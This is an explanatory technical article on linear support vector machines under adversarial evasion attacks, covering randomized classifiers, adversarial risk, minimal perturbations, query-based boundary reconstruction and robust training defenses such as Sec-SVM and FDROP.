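# Randomized support vector machines and the robustness of linear decision boundaries to adversarial attacks

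## What are support vector machines, evasion attacks and randomized classifiers?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that learns from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into two classes. A linear SVM separates the classes with a hyperplane, a flat boundary (a line if each input consists of two numbers, a plane if it consists of three), and labels each input by the side on which it falls. Security engineers use SVMs to detect spam, malware and network intrusions, where attackers have a motive to get inputs onto the wrong side of the boundary. An attacker who learns where a fixed boundary lies can work out how to cross it. A randomized SVM instead draws a boundary from a probability distribution to classify the input, so even an attacker who knows the distribution does not know which boundary will be used.

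Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, note that randomization has recently drawn a lot of attention as a way to improve robustness, and that most of the theory covers only two-class problems. This gap matters little for the linear SVM, which is itself a two-class method.

### The linear SVM

An SVM treats an input as a list x of d numbers, its features. In a spam filter a feature might record whether a certain word occurs in a message (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). The trained classifier consists of one weight per feature, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes the score

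f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and outputs the label +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. The vector w gives the boundary its orientation and b shifts it. In the convention of Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, +1 marks the malicious class and −1 the legitimate one.

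Take a toy filter, filter A, that looks at three words: "cheap" with weight 2, "pills" with weight 1 and "meeting" with weight −2, with b = 0.5. A message that contains "cheap" and "pills" scores 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so it is spam. A message that contains only "meeting" scores −1.5 and goes through. (The filter is a strict one, since a message with none of the three words scores 0.5 and counts as spam.)

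Usually many hyperplanes separate the training examples, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so the SVM fixes their scale by requiring y·f(x) to be at least 1 for every training example x with true label y. Examples where y·f(x) equals 1 lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, so a shorter w gives a wider margin.

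Real data seldom let every example meet the requirement. The hinge loss charges each example for its shortfall:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

A spam message with score 3.5 costs nothing. One with score 0.5 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and costs 0.5. One with score −0.5 is on the wrong side and costs 1.5. Training then looks for the w and b that minimize

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the hinge losses over the training examples).

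The first term, the regularization, penalizes large weights and so widens the margin. The constant C sets how much avoiding violations matters relative to widening the margin.

In the solution, the vector w is a weighted sum of training examples, and every example safely beyond the margin has weight zero. Deleting those examples and retraining would give the same boundary. The examples with nonzero weight are called support vectors, although Biggio and colleagues use that name only for the ones exactly on the margin and call the ones that violate it error vectors. An SVM can also draw curved boundaries by replacing the inner products between examples with a kernel function, so that the hyperplane lies in a transformed feature space.

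A wide margin generally reduces errors on new data, but the argument for this depends on the assumption that the new data come from the same source as the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this assumption stationarity, and an adversary deliberately violates it.

### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at prediction time so that the classifier mislabels it, without changing the training data. Suppose the sender of the spam message above misspells "cheap" as "che4p", which readers will still understand, and adds the word "meeting". For filter A, the first feature drops from 1 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 1, so the new score is 0 + 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the message goes through. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, traces the first work on such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that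 a few such edits could fool linear spam filters without making the message much harder to read.

An evasion attack leaves the trained w and b unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that training produces the wrong w and b. Biggio and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds harmless PDF files with typical malware features to a malware detector's training set, so that the detector learns to let real malware with those features pass.

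How strong an evasion attack is depends on how much the attacker may change. Write δ for the difference between the altered input and the original. In the spam example δ = (−1, 0, +1). Three ways of measuring its size are common:

- the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, which gives 2 here (with 0/1 word features it simply counts the words that changed);
- the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √2 or about 1.41;
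- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, which is 1.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm, so it can only be interpreted if the norm is known. For CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour images, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, list a typical ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and typical ℓ2 budgets of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An attacker who shifts each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image by 0.031 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than double the largest of these ℓ2 budgets.

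For images, a small perturbation norm is a proxy for a change that a person would not notice. It is a less accurate proxy for the limits on spam and malware. A spammer can use odd spellings that the reader notices, as long as the offer stays legible, and a malware writer can change anything that does not stop the program from working. Biggio and Roli describe malware detectors for which the attacker can add instructions that never run, and so can raise certain feature values but not lower them. A norm ball (all inputs within distance ε of the original) is a convenient model of such limits, but it includes some changes that no attacker could make and excludes some that an attacker could.

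The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. An attacker with perfect knowledge, often called a white-box attacker, knows w and b. A limited-knowledge attacker, in the terms of Biggio and colleagues, knows which features the filter uses and which algorithm trained it, but not the weights. Such an attacker can gather similar messages, label them by querying the filter, and train a substitute SVM on them to plan the attack. Biggio and Roli add the black-box attacker, who has little beyond the answers to queries, though they note that even this attacker knows what the system is for and roughly what kind of features it must use.

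Designers usually test against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because this gives the worst case and because secrets leak. Biggio and colleagues warn that relying on unjustified secrets can lead to catastrophic failures. A randomized SVM relies on one small secret, the outcome of the random draw. The designer can publish the training data, the algorithm and the entire distribution over boundaries.

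### Randomized classifiers

A fixed classifier always gives the same input the same label. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines a probabilistic classifier as a function that assigns each input a probability for every label, and the system then samples a label from these probabilities. The standard way to build such a classifier is to place a probability distribution μ on a set of fixed classifiers. For a randomized SVM, μ is a distribution over pairs (w, b), and the probability that input x receives the label +1 is the probability that w·x + b ≥ 0 when (w, b) is drawn from μ. The label almost always stays the same between draws if the input is far from all the likely boundaries, but it can vary if the input lies among them.

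The distribution can be a mixture (a finite list of boundaries with stated probabilities) or continuous, such as a trained weight vector plus random noise. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that a fixed classifier is the special case in which μ puts all its probability on one boundary. So the best distribution over a set of boundaries always does at least as well as the best single boundary in that set, but the claim that it does better needs proof.

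A second toy filter, filter B, has the weights for "cheap" and "pills" swapped, so its weights are 1, 2 and −2, and again b = 0.5. It stops the altered message, which scores 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5. To get past B, the spammer has to misspell "pills" and leave "cheap" alone, but that version scores 0.5 on filter A, which stops it. No change to two words or fewer gets past both filters. If the mail provider chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, the benefit depends on when it tosses the coin.

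If the provider tosses the coin once and keeps the result, the spammer can send one version, see whether it arrives, and send the other if it does not. After at most two messages, the spammer knows which filter is running and faces a fixed classifier from then on.

If a new filter is drawn at random for every prediction, the spammer cannot learn from one message's success which filter will be applied to the next. Either version gets through half the time. However, the same message can receive different labels on different days, which is unacceptable in some applications. *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, a 2024 paper on classifiers that add noise to their inputs, gives this as a reason to remove the randomness. It describes how to fix several random draws in advance and reuse them for every prediction, so that an input always gets the same label.

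A majority vote also uses many boundaries, but its output is deterministic. If 60 of 100 boundaries label a message as spam, the vote stops that message every time, whereas a boundary drawn at random from the same 100 lets it through with probability 0.4. Pinot and colleagues stressed in their 2020 paper that once a majority agrees, the remaining votes have no effect, while under sampling each classifier contributes in proportion to its probability, whatever the others do. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) similarly distinguishes a randomized ensemble, which picks member i with probability αᵢ, from a deterministic one, which adds up the members' numerical outputs and takes the label with the highest total. An ensemble that averages the scores of linear SVMs has a single hyperplane as its boundary, because the average of functions of the form w·x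 + b also has that form. A majority vote need not reduce to one hyperplane, and its boundary can have corners.

The word "randomized" also has another meaning in the SVM literature. In *A Randomized Algorithm for Large Scale Support Vector Learning*, Krishnan, Bhattacharyya and Hariharan train an SVM by working through random subsets of the data, to handle large data sets. Other methods pass the inputs through randomly chosen functions, called random features, and then train a linear SVM on the result. In both cases the randomness normally ends with training, leaving one fixed boundary, and an attacker can attack it like any other.

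### Adversarial risk

The usual yardstick for all these classifiers is adversarial risk: the expected error when the attacker replaces every input with the worst one within the budget. For a fixed classifier h it is

R_ε(h) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ],

where (x, y) is an input with its true label and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 if not. (Mathematicians write a supremum in place of the maximum, since a single worst input need not exist.) For a randomized classifier with distribution μ, a probability takes the place of the 0-or-1 error:

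R_ε(μ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of P(h(x′) ≠ y), with h drawn from μ ].

The operations in the second formula follow the order of the moves. The defender commits to μ, the attacker studies it and picks x′, and only then does the system draw h. In the 2023 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the attacker full access to the classifier and unlimited queries, but the attacker can neither see nor influence the random draw. If the system drew h before the attacker moved, the maximum would sit inside the average over h, and the result would be the average of the adversarial risks of the individual boundaries. This average is never smaller than the risk in the second formula and is often larger. It is also the correct risk when the system draws one boundary and keeps it, once the attacker has found out which one it is.

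For the message with "cheap" and "pills" and an ℓ1 budget of 2, filters A and B each have an adversarial loss of 1. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the loss to ½ if the coin is tossed after the spammer's move, but the loss stays at 1 if the spammer sees the result first. A third fixed filter, with weights 1.5, 1.5 and −1.9 and the same b, does better than the mixture. It stops every version of this message that the budget allows, so its loss is 0.

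Some adversarial risk is unavoidable. The attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so adversarial risk is at least as high as the ordinary error rate. If a spam message and a legitimate message are less than 2ε apart, the attacker can also move both to the same point between them, where no classifier can be right about both. A randomized classifier can only divide the error between the two messages. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that zero adversarial risk is possible only when the classes are at least 2ε apart.

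*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that, without an attacker, the lowest achievable risk is the same with and without randomization. The ordinary risk of a randomized classifier is the average of the risks of the classifiers it draws from, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. This argument fails when there is an attacker, because the input that is worst for the randomized classifier need not be the worst for any of the individual classifiers.

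## Why can a small change push an input across a linear SVM's boundary?

A linear SVM adds up contributions from all its features, so an attacker who knows the weights can push every feature in the harmful direction at once. If there are many features, each change can be tiny and the total can still move the input across the boundary. Because the score is linear, a short formula gives the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and the attacker does not have to search for it.

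### The shortest path to the boundary

Changing an input from x to x + δ changes its score to

f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ.

To bring a correctly classified input with label y to the boundary, the attacker needs w·δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖, and it reaches that value only if δ points along w or directly against it. So no change shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ reaches the boundary, and the change

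δ = −y · (|f(x)|/‖w‖) · (w/‖w‖)

reaches it with exactly that length. A slightly longer step in the same direction crosses it. To find out whether any change of ℓ2 length ε can flip an input's label, it is enough to try one step of that length along w and one against it, as Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, prove.

Filter A has weights 2, 1 and −2, so ‖w‖ = 3. The spam message with "cheap" and "pills" scores 3.5 and lies 3.5/3, or about 1.17, from the boundary. The shortest change that reaches the boundary lowers "cheap" by 0.78, lowers "pills" by 0.39 and raises "meeting" by 0.78. The spammer can only add or remove whole words, so the actual edit was a little longer, at 1.41.

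For other norms, only the denominator changes. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value that w·u can take when u has size 1 in the attacker's norm. A budget of ε therefore lets the attacker move the score by up to ε‖w‖\*, and the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖\*. For the same spam message, and ignoring that words come whole, this gives:

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w | Cheapest change | Distance |
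| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm, 3 | every feature, in proportion to its weight | 1.17 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm, 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | every feature with a nonzero weight, by the same amount | 0.70 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ norm, 2 | a single feature with the largest weight | 1.75 |

The formula also implies that, apart from ties, the adversarial risk of a fixed linear SVM is the share of inputs for which y·f(x) is less than ε‖w‖\*.

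The choice of norm matters much more when there are many features. For example, a 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1. If an SVM gives each pixel the weight 1/28, the ℓ2 norm of w is 1 and its ℓ1 norm is 784/28 = 28. An image with score 1.4 is then 1.4 from the boundary in ℓ2 but only 1.4/28 = 0.05 in ℓ∞, so darkening every pixel by 5% of the brightness range is enough to reach the boundary. An attacker who could change only one pixel would have to change it by 39.2, which is impossible. If the SVM instead put a weight of 1 on one pixel and 0 on the rest, w would have the same ℓ2 norm, but the ℓ∞ distance would be 1.4.

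### Why random noise does so little

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 784 pixels goes up or down by 0.05. These changes are as large as the attacker's, but their effects on the score mostly cancel. The sum of 784 random signs is typically about √784 = 28 in size, so the score moves by about 28 × 0.05/28 = 0.05. The attacker moves it by 1.4, which is 28 times as much. In d dimensions, a change in a random direction typically moves the score √d times less than an equally long change along w.

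Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a theorem about this in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They measured robustness to noise as the greatest length at which a random change flips the label in at most a share p of directions. For a linear classifier and p below 1/12, the average of this length over the inputs is between √d/√(2 ln(2/p)) and √d/√(1 − 12p) times the average distance to the boundary. With p = 1% and d = 784 pixels, it is between about 8.6 and 30 times that distance.

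They then trained a linear SVM to tell the handwritten digits 4 and 5 apart, using 2,000 MNIST images, each scaled to length 1. It got 7% of the test images wrong. The average attack needed a change of length 0.08, whereas random changes could reach 0.97 before 1% of them flipped the label. On CIFAR images of airplanes and cars, the two figures were 0.04 and 0.94. The ratios, about 12 and 24, are smaller than √d (28 and 55) because the random figure depends on the 1% of directions that flip the label most easily. In a normal distribution, the top 1% of values lie at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and dividing 28 and 55 by 2.33 gives almost exactly the measured ratios. A designer who tests a linear SVM only with random noise will therefore overestimate its resistance to attack by a factor that grows with the number of features.

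### How the data limit every linear classifier

Better training cannot move the boundary arbitrarily far from the data. Take two equally common classes and a linear classifier that makes no errors on them. Each input then lies y·f(x)/‖w‖ from the boundary. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average inputs of the two classes. Averaging the distances gives

average distance = w·(m₊ − m₋)/(2‖w‖) ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖.

The constant b cancels because it adds to the distances of one class and subtracts from those of the other. The inequality again follows from Cauchy–Schwarz.

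Fawzi and colleagues extended the bound to classifiers that make errors. If b = 0 and no input is longer than M, the average distance is at most

½‖m₊ − m₋‖ + 2M · (error rate).

The bound holds for every training method, including those designed to resist attacks, and for every hyperplane that a randomized SVM can draw.

They built a task in which the limit is severe. Every image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. People would use the line's orientation, but a linear classifier has to use total brightness because the classes are not linearly separable without the brightness difference. With 50 × 50 pixels and a shift of 0.002 per pixel, it makes no errors, yet the average distance to the boundary is only 0.1, even though the line stands out from the background by 1. No error-free linear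 classifier has a larger average distance on this task. For 2 × 2 images, they gave a quadratic classifier that detects orientation. An attacker needs a change of about 0.71 to fool it, however small the brightness difference is.

The class averages were also close together on the real images, where the first term of the bound was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the CIFAR images. The average distance from an image to the linear SVM's boundary was 0.08 for the digits and 0.04 for CIFAR, several times smaller than the average distance to the nearest image of the other class, which was 0.72 and 0.39. The full bound is loose here. With M = 1 and training errors of 4.8% and 14.5%, it allows average distances to the boundary of about 0.24 and 0.35. The bound restricts accurate classifiers much more than inaccurate ones.

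Linearity is only part of the explanation. An SVM with a curved boundary raised the average distance on the digits to 0.32, but none of the SVMs tested exceeded 0.06 on the CIFAR images.

### Accurate but not robust

The class-mean bound does not explain how an SVM can be nearly optimal in accuracy and still much easier to attack than necessary. Shi and Ding answered this with exact formulas for a simple model. The two classes have means +μ and −μ, and each of the d features has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The most accurate classifier has its weight vector along μ, which they call the signal direction. Its error rate is 1 − Φ(‖μ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The error rate is 2.3% when the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/σ is 2, and about 0.1% when it is 3.

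An adversarial example of x is an input within ε of x that gets a different label. A strong adversarial example must also differ from x by no more than a second, smaller limit s along the signal direction. The second limit is needed because a shift of 2‖μ‖ along that direction turns one class exactly into the other, so a person would relabel the input too. A strong adversarial example keeps most of the evidence for the original class, so the classifier changes its label but a person would not.

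Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the class averages, but w is off the signal direction by an angle θ. Then

- error rate = 1 − Φ( (‖μ‖/σ) cos θ );
- adversarial risk = 1 − Φ( (‖μ‖/σ) cos θ − ε/σ );
- adversarial risk, strong examples only = 1 − Φ( ((‖μ‖ − s)/σ) cos θ − (√(ε² − s²)/σ) sin θ ).

(The third formula applies when s is at most ε cos θ.) Shi and Ding set the budget in proportion to the noise, whose typical length is √d·σ. With ε = η√d·σ and s = η‖μ‖, a value of η = 0.1 means an attack one tenth as long as the noise already in the input. The formulas give the following values for d = 361 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2:

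| | Optimal boundary | Boundary tilted by 20° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate without attack | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial risk, η = 0.1 | 46% | 51% |
| Strong examples only, η = 0.1 | 3.6% | 15% |
| Adversarial risk, η = 0.3 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Strong examples only, η = 0.3 | 8.1% | 73% |

The tilt lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, but at η = 0.3 it multiplies the risk from strong examples by nine. A tilted weight vector gives small weights to features that carry no information about the class. The noise in these features mostly cancels without an attacker, but an attacker can use almost the whole budget to shift them so that their effects add up. At η = 0.3 the budget is 5.7σ, so the tilt gives the attacker about 5.7 · sin θ standard deviations, and keeping this below 0.1 requires a tilt of at most one degree. The error rate approaches its optimum as long as θ goes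 to zero, but because the budget grows like √d, the strong risk approaches its optimum only if θ shrinks faster than 1/√d.

In the experiments, Shi and Ding drew 5,000 points with 361 features, only one of which carried the signal, and trained scikit-learn's default linear SVM on 4,000 of them. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, with η at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and the measured rates agreed closely with the formulas. The SVM classified well once the signal-to-noise ratio passed 2, but it resisted attacks of either kind only at much higher ratios. Setting all but its ten largest weights to zero brought the strong risk close to the optimum, but not when they spread the same signal evenly over all the features.

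They conclude that designers should aim for robustness to strong examples only, because robustness to all adversarial examples requires a signal-to-noise ratio that grows like √d. The argument is weaker for spam filters because the attacker may also move along the signal direction, so the higher figures in the table remain relevant there. Also, nobody knows the signal direction exactly on real data.

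### What a wide margin promises

An SVM maximizes its margin, and an attacker whose ℓ2 budget is below 1/‖w‖ cannot flip any training example that respects that margin. This guarantee does not cover new inputs, which can fall anywhere, including right next to the boundary, where a small change is enough to push them across.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. In the 784-pixel example, the margin is 1 in ℓ2 but only 1/28, about 0.036, in ℓ∞. The SVM with all its weight on one pixel has a margin of 1 in both norms. The term ½‖w‖² in the training objective is the same for both SVMs, so minimizing it does not favor the one-pixel SVM. If an SVM uses a kernel, the margin is a distance in the transformed feature space and may not correspond closely to distances between actual inputs.

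The margin is the smallest distance from any input to the boundary, whereas Fawzi and colleagues measure the average distance. Two SVMs can have equal margins even if most inputs lie just outside the margin in one and far from it in the other. An attacker who can move inputs slightly farther than the margin will succeed much more often against the first. Even the widest possible margin can be small. If the classes are separable and equally common, the margin cannot exceed the average distance, which is at most half the distance between the class means, ½‖m₊ − m₋‖. In the task with the lines, the widest possible margin is 0.1.

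### Finding the boundary by queries

The formulas above require the weights, but an attacker can work them out from the labels the classifier returns. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who knows the features, can submit any input and see its label, and starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it lets through. The attacker wants to get a particular message past the classifier while changing it as little as possible, where each unit of change in feature i counts as aᵢ.

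For continuous features, their method works as follows. Filter A serves as the example, as if words could occur in fractional amounts.

1. Start from the flagged input and change its features one at a time to match the harmless one. When the label flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change reveals its sign. Going from "cheap, pills" to "meeting", the label flips when "meeting" rises from 0 to 1, so "meeting" has a negative weight. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, so the attacker can call this weight −1.
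2. Use binary search on that feature to find the boundary. With the other two words absent, it lies at "meeting" = 0.25. Then step one unit further into the harmless side, to 1.25, where the rescaled score is −1.
3. From there, raise or lower each remaining feature until the label flips. "Cheap" has to rise by 1, so its weight is 1. "Pills" has to rise by 2, so its weight is ½.

The attacker now has the weights 1, ½ and −1, which are filter A's weights divided by 2, and can calculate b from the boundary point in step 2. The minimum-cost attack changes only the feature with the largest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ. The number of queries per line search grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If one search takes ten queries, attacking an SVM with 784 features takes fewer than 9,000 in total. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost with a polynomial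 number of queries.

Real word features are either 0 or 1, which makes exact reconstruction much harder. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the attacker doesn't need an exact reconstruction. If all changes count equally, the attacker can start with a harmless message and make it more like the desired spam, undoing single differences or replacing two differences with one, as long as the message still gets past the filter. The result differs from the desired spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes.

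Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, introduced a multi-line search that doesn't reconstruct the weights. It works whenever the flagged inputs form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). A linear SVM meets this condition, and so does a system that flags a message only when several linear filters all flag it. The set of all inputs within a weighted ℓ1 distance C of the attacker's starting input has two corners per feature, one where the whole change goes into raising that feature and one where it goes into lowering it. If the filter flags every corner, convexity implies that it flags everything in between, so no attack within distance C can work.

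This turns the attack into a binary search on the cost. The attacker tries the corners at some cost C. If one gets through, C becomes the new upper limit, and the attacker can drop every direction flagged at that cost. If none does, C becomes the new lower limit. For filter A with equal costs, two of the six corners get through at cost 2 and none at cost 1.5, so the minimum, 1.75, lies between them. With D features and L steps of binary search, this takes at most 2·D·L queries. For 784 features, a starting upper limit 1,000 times the lower, and a precision of 1%, L is 10 and the maximum is 15,680 queries. A variant that follows one direction for about √L steps before checking the others lowers the worst case to roughly 12,500. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a longer version of the same work, points out that estimating the whole boundary of a convex region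 is hard in general. However, the attacker needs only one low-cost input that gets through.

Both methods treat each answer as final, which is correct unless the system makes a fresh random draw for every query. They also assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, an idealization that both groups of researchers acknowledge.

### A test without free choice of features

Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, tested a case where that assumption fails. The systems they attacked identify people by their EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. One of them uses a separate linear SVM for each enrolled person. Each SVM is linear in about 500 features that the system computes from how the electrode signals vary together, not in the signals themselves. An attacker who alters a recording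 therefore changes many features at once, in ways that are hard to control.

The attacker has someone else's recording and 1,000 attempts to alter it so that the system accepts it as the target's. Tapal and Bagley set the acceptance threshold to reject about 10% of genuine attempts. One attack chose among eight ready-made kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or mixing two channels, and used the system's accept or reject decisions to learn which worked best. Another used the same feedback to train a neural network to produce the alterations.

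For recordings of people watching a rapid stream of images, the ready-made alterations got past the SVM in only about 1% of attempts. The neural network succeeded in about 19%, although it had no more access to the SVM. Its successful alterations were large, 32 to 48% of the original signal's magnitude, and results varied widely from person to person. For recordings of imagined hand movements, no attack succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. For recordings of people at rest, 74 to 87% of the altered recordings got past the SVM, but this is weak evidence about the attacks because the SVM could hardly tell resting people apart even from unaltered recordings.

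The gap between 1% and 19% shows that such tests can be misleading. Anyone who had tried only the ready-made alterations would have concluded that the SVM was nearly immune.

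## How robust can a single fixed SVM be made?

A designer can use the formula for the smallest successful adversarial change to train a classifier that resists such changes. For a linear SVM, this training takes little extra computation, and the resulting robustness is the baseline that a randomized SVM must exceed.

### The worst-case hinge loss

An attacker with budget ε can lower y·f(x) by up to ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. The hinge loss depends only on y·f(x), so the largest loss the attacker can cause is

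worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖\*).

Robust training chooses the w and b that minimize the sum of these losses over the training examples, usually plus the standard penalty ½‖w‖². Any input the attacker can push across the boundary has a worst-case hinge loss of at least 1, so the average loss is an upper bound on the adversarial risk for the same inputs.

The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. It is convex because y·f(x) is linear in w and b, every norm is convex, and taking the maximum with zero and summing over examples both preserve convexity. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets it is a quadratic program, like ordinary SVM training. Minimizing the adversarial risk directly would not be a convex problem, because each error counts as 1 however narrow it is.

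For filter A and an ℓ1 budget of 2, the spam message with score 3.5 has a worst-case hinge loss of 1 − 3.5 + 2 · 2 = 1.5. This equals the loss on the version with "che4p" and "meeting", which scores −0.5. For the filter with weights 1.5, 1.5 and −1.9, the formula gives 1 − 3.5 + 2 · 1.9 = 1.3, which would mean that the attacker could get past it. But the worst permitted edit scores 0.1, so the filter still catches it, and its loss is 0.9. The formula gives a higher loss because the norm ball includes raising "meeting" by 2, whereas a word is either present or absent. When features have a limited range, the formula can therefore overestimate the worst-case loss.

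### What ordinary regularization already does

The penalty on large weights in an ordinary SVM already gives some protection. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, worked out exactly how much. They imagine an attacker who sees w and b and then moves the training inputs, as a stand-in for moving future ones. The attacker has one budget for the whole training set: the lengths of all the moves may add up to at most c. If no hyperplane separates the training data, the largest total hinge loss this attacker can cause is

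c‖w‖\* + (sum of the ordinary hinge losses).

Minimizing the worst case is therefore the same as ordinary training with the penalty c‖w‖\*.

The proof uses the fact that the data are not separable, so every choice of w and b misclassifies some training example. That example's hinge loss is positive, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on it raises the loss by the full c‖w‖\*. Splitting the budget cannot raise the loss more, since each example's loss rises by at most its share of the budget times ‖w‖\*. If the data are separable, part of the budget may not raise the loss because some examples start beyond the margin, so the formula gives only an upper bound.

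The usual SVM penalizes ½‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖, but the two penalties give the same boundaries when their constants match. Comparing derivatives at the solution shows that an SVM trained with the constant C is robust to a shared ℓ2 budget of c = ‖w‖/C. Suppose filter A, which has ‖w‖ = 3, had been trained on 1,000 inseparable messages with C = 1. The shared budget would be 3, enough to alter two of the 1,000 messages as much as the spammer altered one.

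An evasion attacker has a separate perturbation budget for each input. Xu and colleagues call protection against such attacks overly conservative, because a budget of c for each of m examples allows a total perturbation of mc and can require a penalty m times as large. Their objection makes sense for noise, which rarely pushes every input in the worst direction at once. But spammers do push every input in the worst direction, so a designer who expects evasion needs the worst-case hinge loss with ε for each example and cannot rely on the default penalty.

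### Matching the weights to the attack

The penalty should use the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. If the attacker can change a few features a lot (an ℓ1 budget), the SVM should penalize the largest absolute weight, which spreads the weight evenly over many features. If the attacker can make tiny changes to every feature (an ℓ∞ budget), it should penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many of them to zero.

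In the earlier example with 784 pixels, an image with score 1.4 lies 39.2 from the boundary in ℓ1 if the weights are even, but only 1.4 if all the weight is on one pixel. The corresponding ℓ∞ distances are 0.05 and 1.4. The product of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances is 1.96 for both SVMs, which is the square of their ℓ2 distance. No linear classifier can have a product larger than the square of its ℓ2 distance, because ‖w‖₂² is never larger than ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞. So at a given ℓ2 distance, a designer who has reached this limit can improve protection against one attacker only by weakening it against the other.

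Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested evenly distributed weights on Drebin, an Android malware detector built on a linear SVM, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* Drebin's features are all 0 or 1 and record, for instance, which permissions an app requests and which system functions its code calls. Their version, Sec-SVM, is trained like an ordinary SVM, except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper bound. The designer can set tighter bounds for features that are easier to change.

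The experiments used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Each of the ten runs trained on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. The simulated attacker knew the weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first. It could add any feature but remove only those found in the code, because deleting a permission would break the app. The measure was the share of malware detected when the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps.

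Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. Under attack, changing two features reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while reducing Sec-SVM's rate to 60% took 15 changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give 7.5 times. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the attacker's best single change had about a fifth as much effect on Sec-SVM.

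They also ran malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises program code without targeting any particular detector. Every classifier still detected at least 90% of the malware. As with random noise, an untargeted test alone would have made the ordinary SVM look safe. The evidence from the targeted attacks is also limited, because they altered lists of features rather than working apps. Changing 15 features without breaking the malware may be harder in practice than in the simulation.

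### Training against deletions and disguises

A norm budget lets the attacker raise or lower a feature by the same amount and make the same changes to any input. Some defenses model the attacker more specifically and still keep training convex.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train against an attacker who can set up to K features of each input to zero. The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct label, that is, those with the largest values of y·wⱼxⱼ. The worst-case loss becomes

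max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + (sum of the K largest contributions)).

There are too many possible deletions to list, but a standard duality argument turns the sum into linear constraints, so the method, FDROP, is a quadratic program. It has about one variable for every feature of every example. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, that is about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

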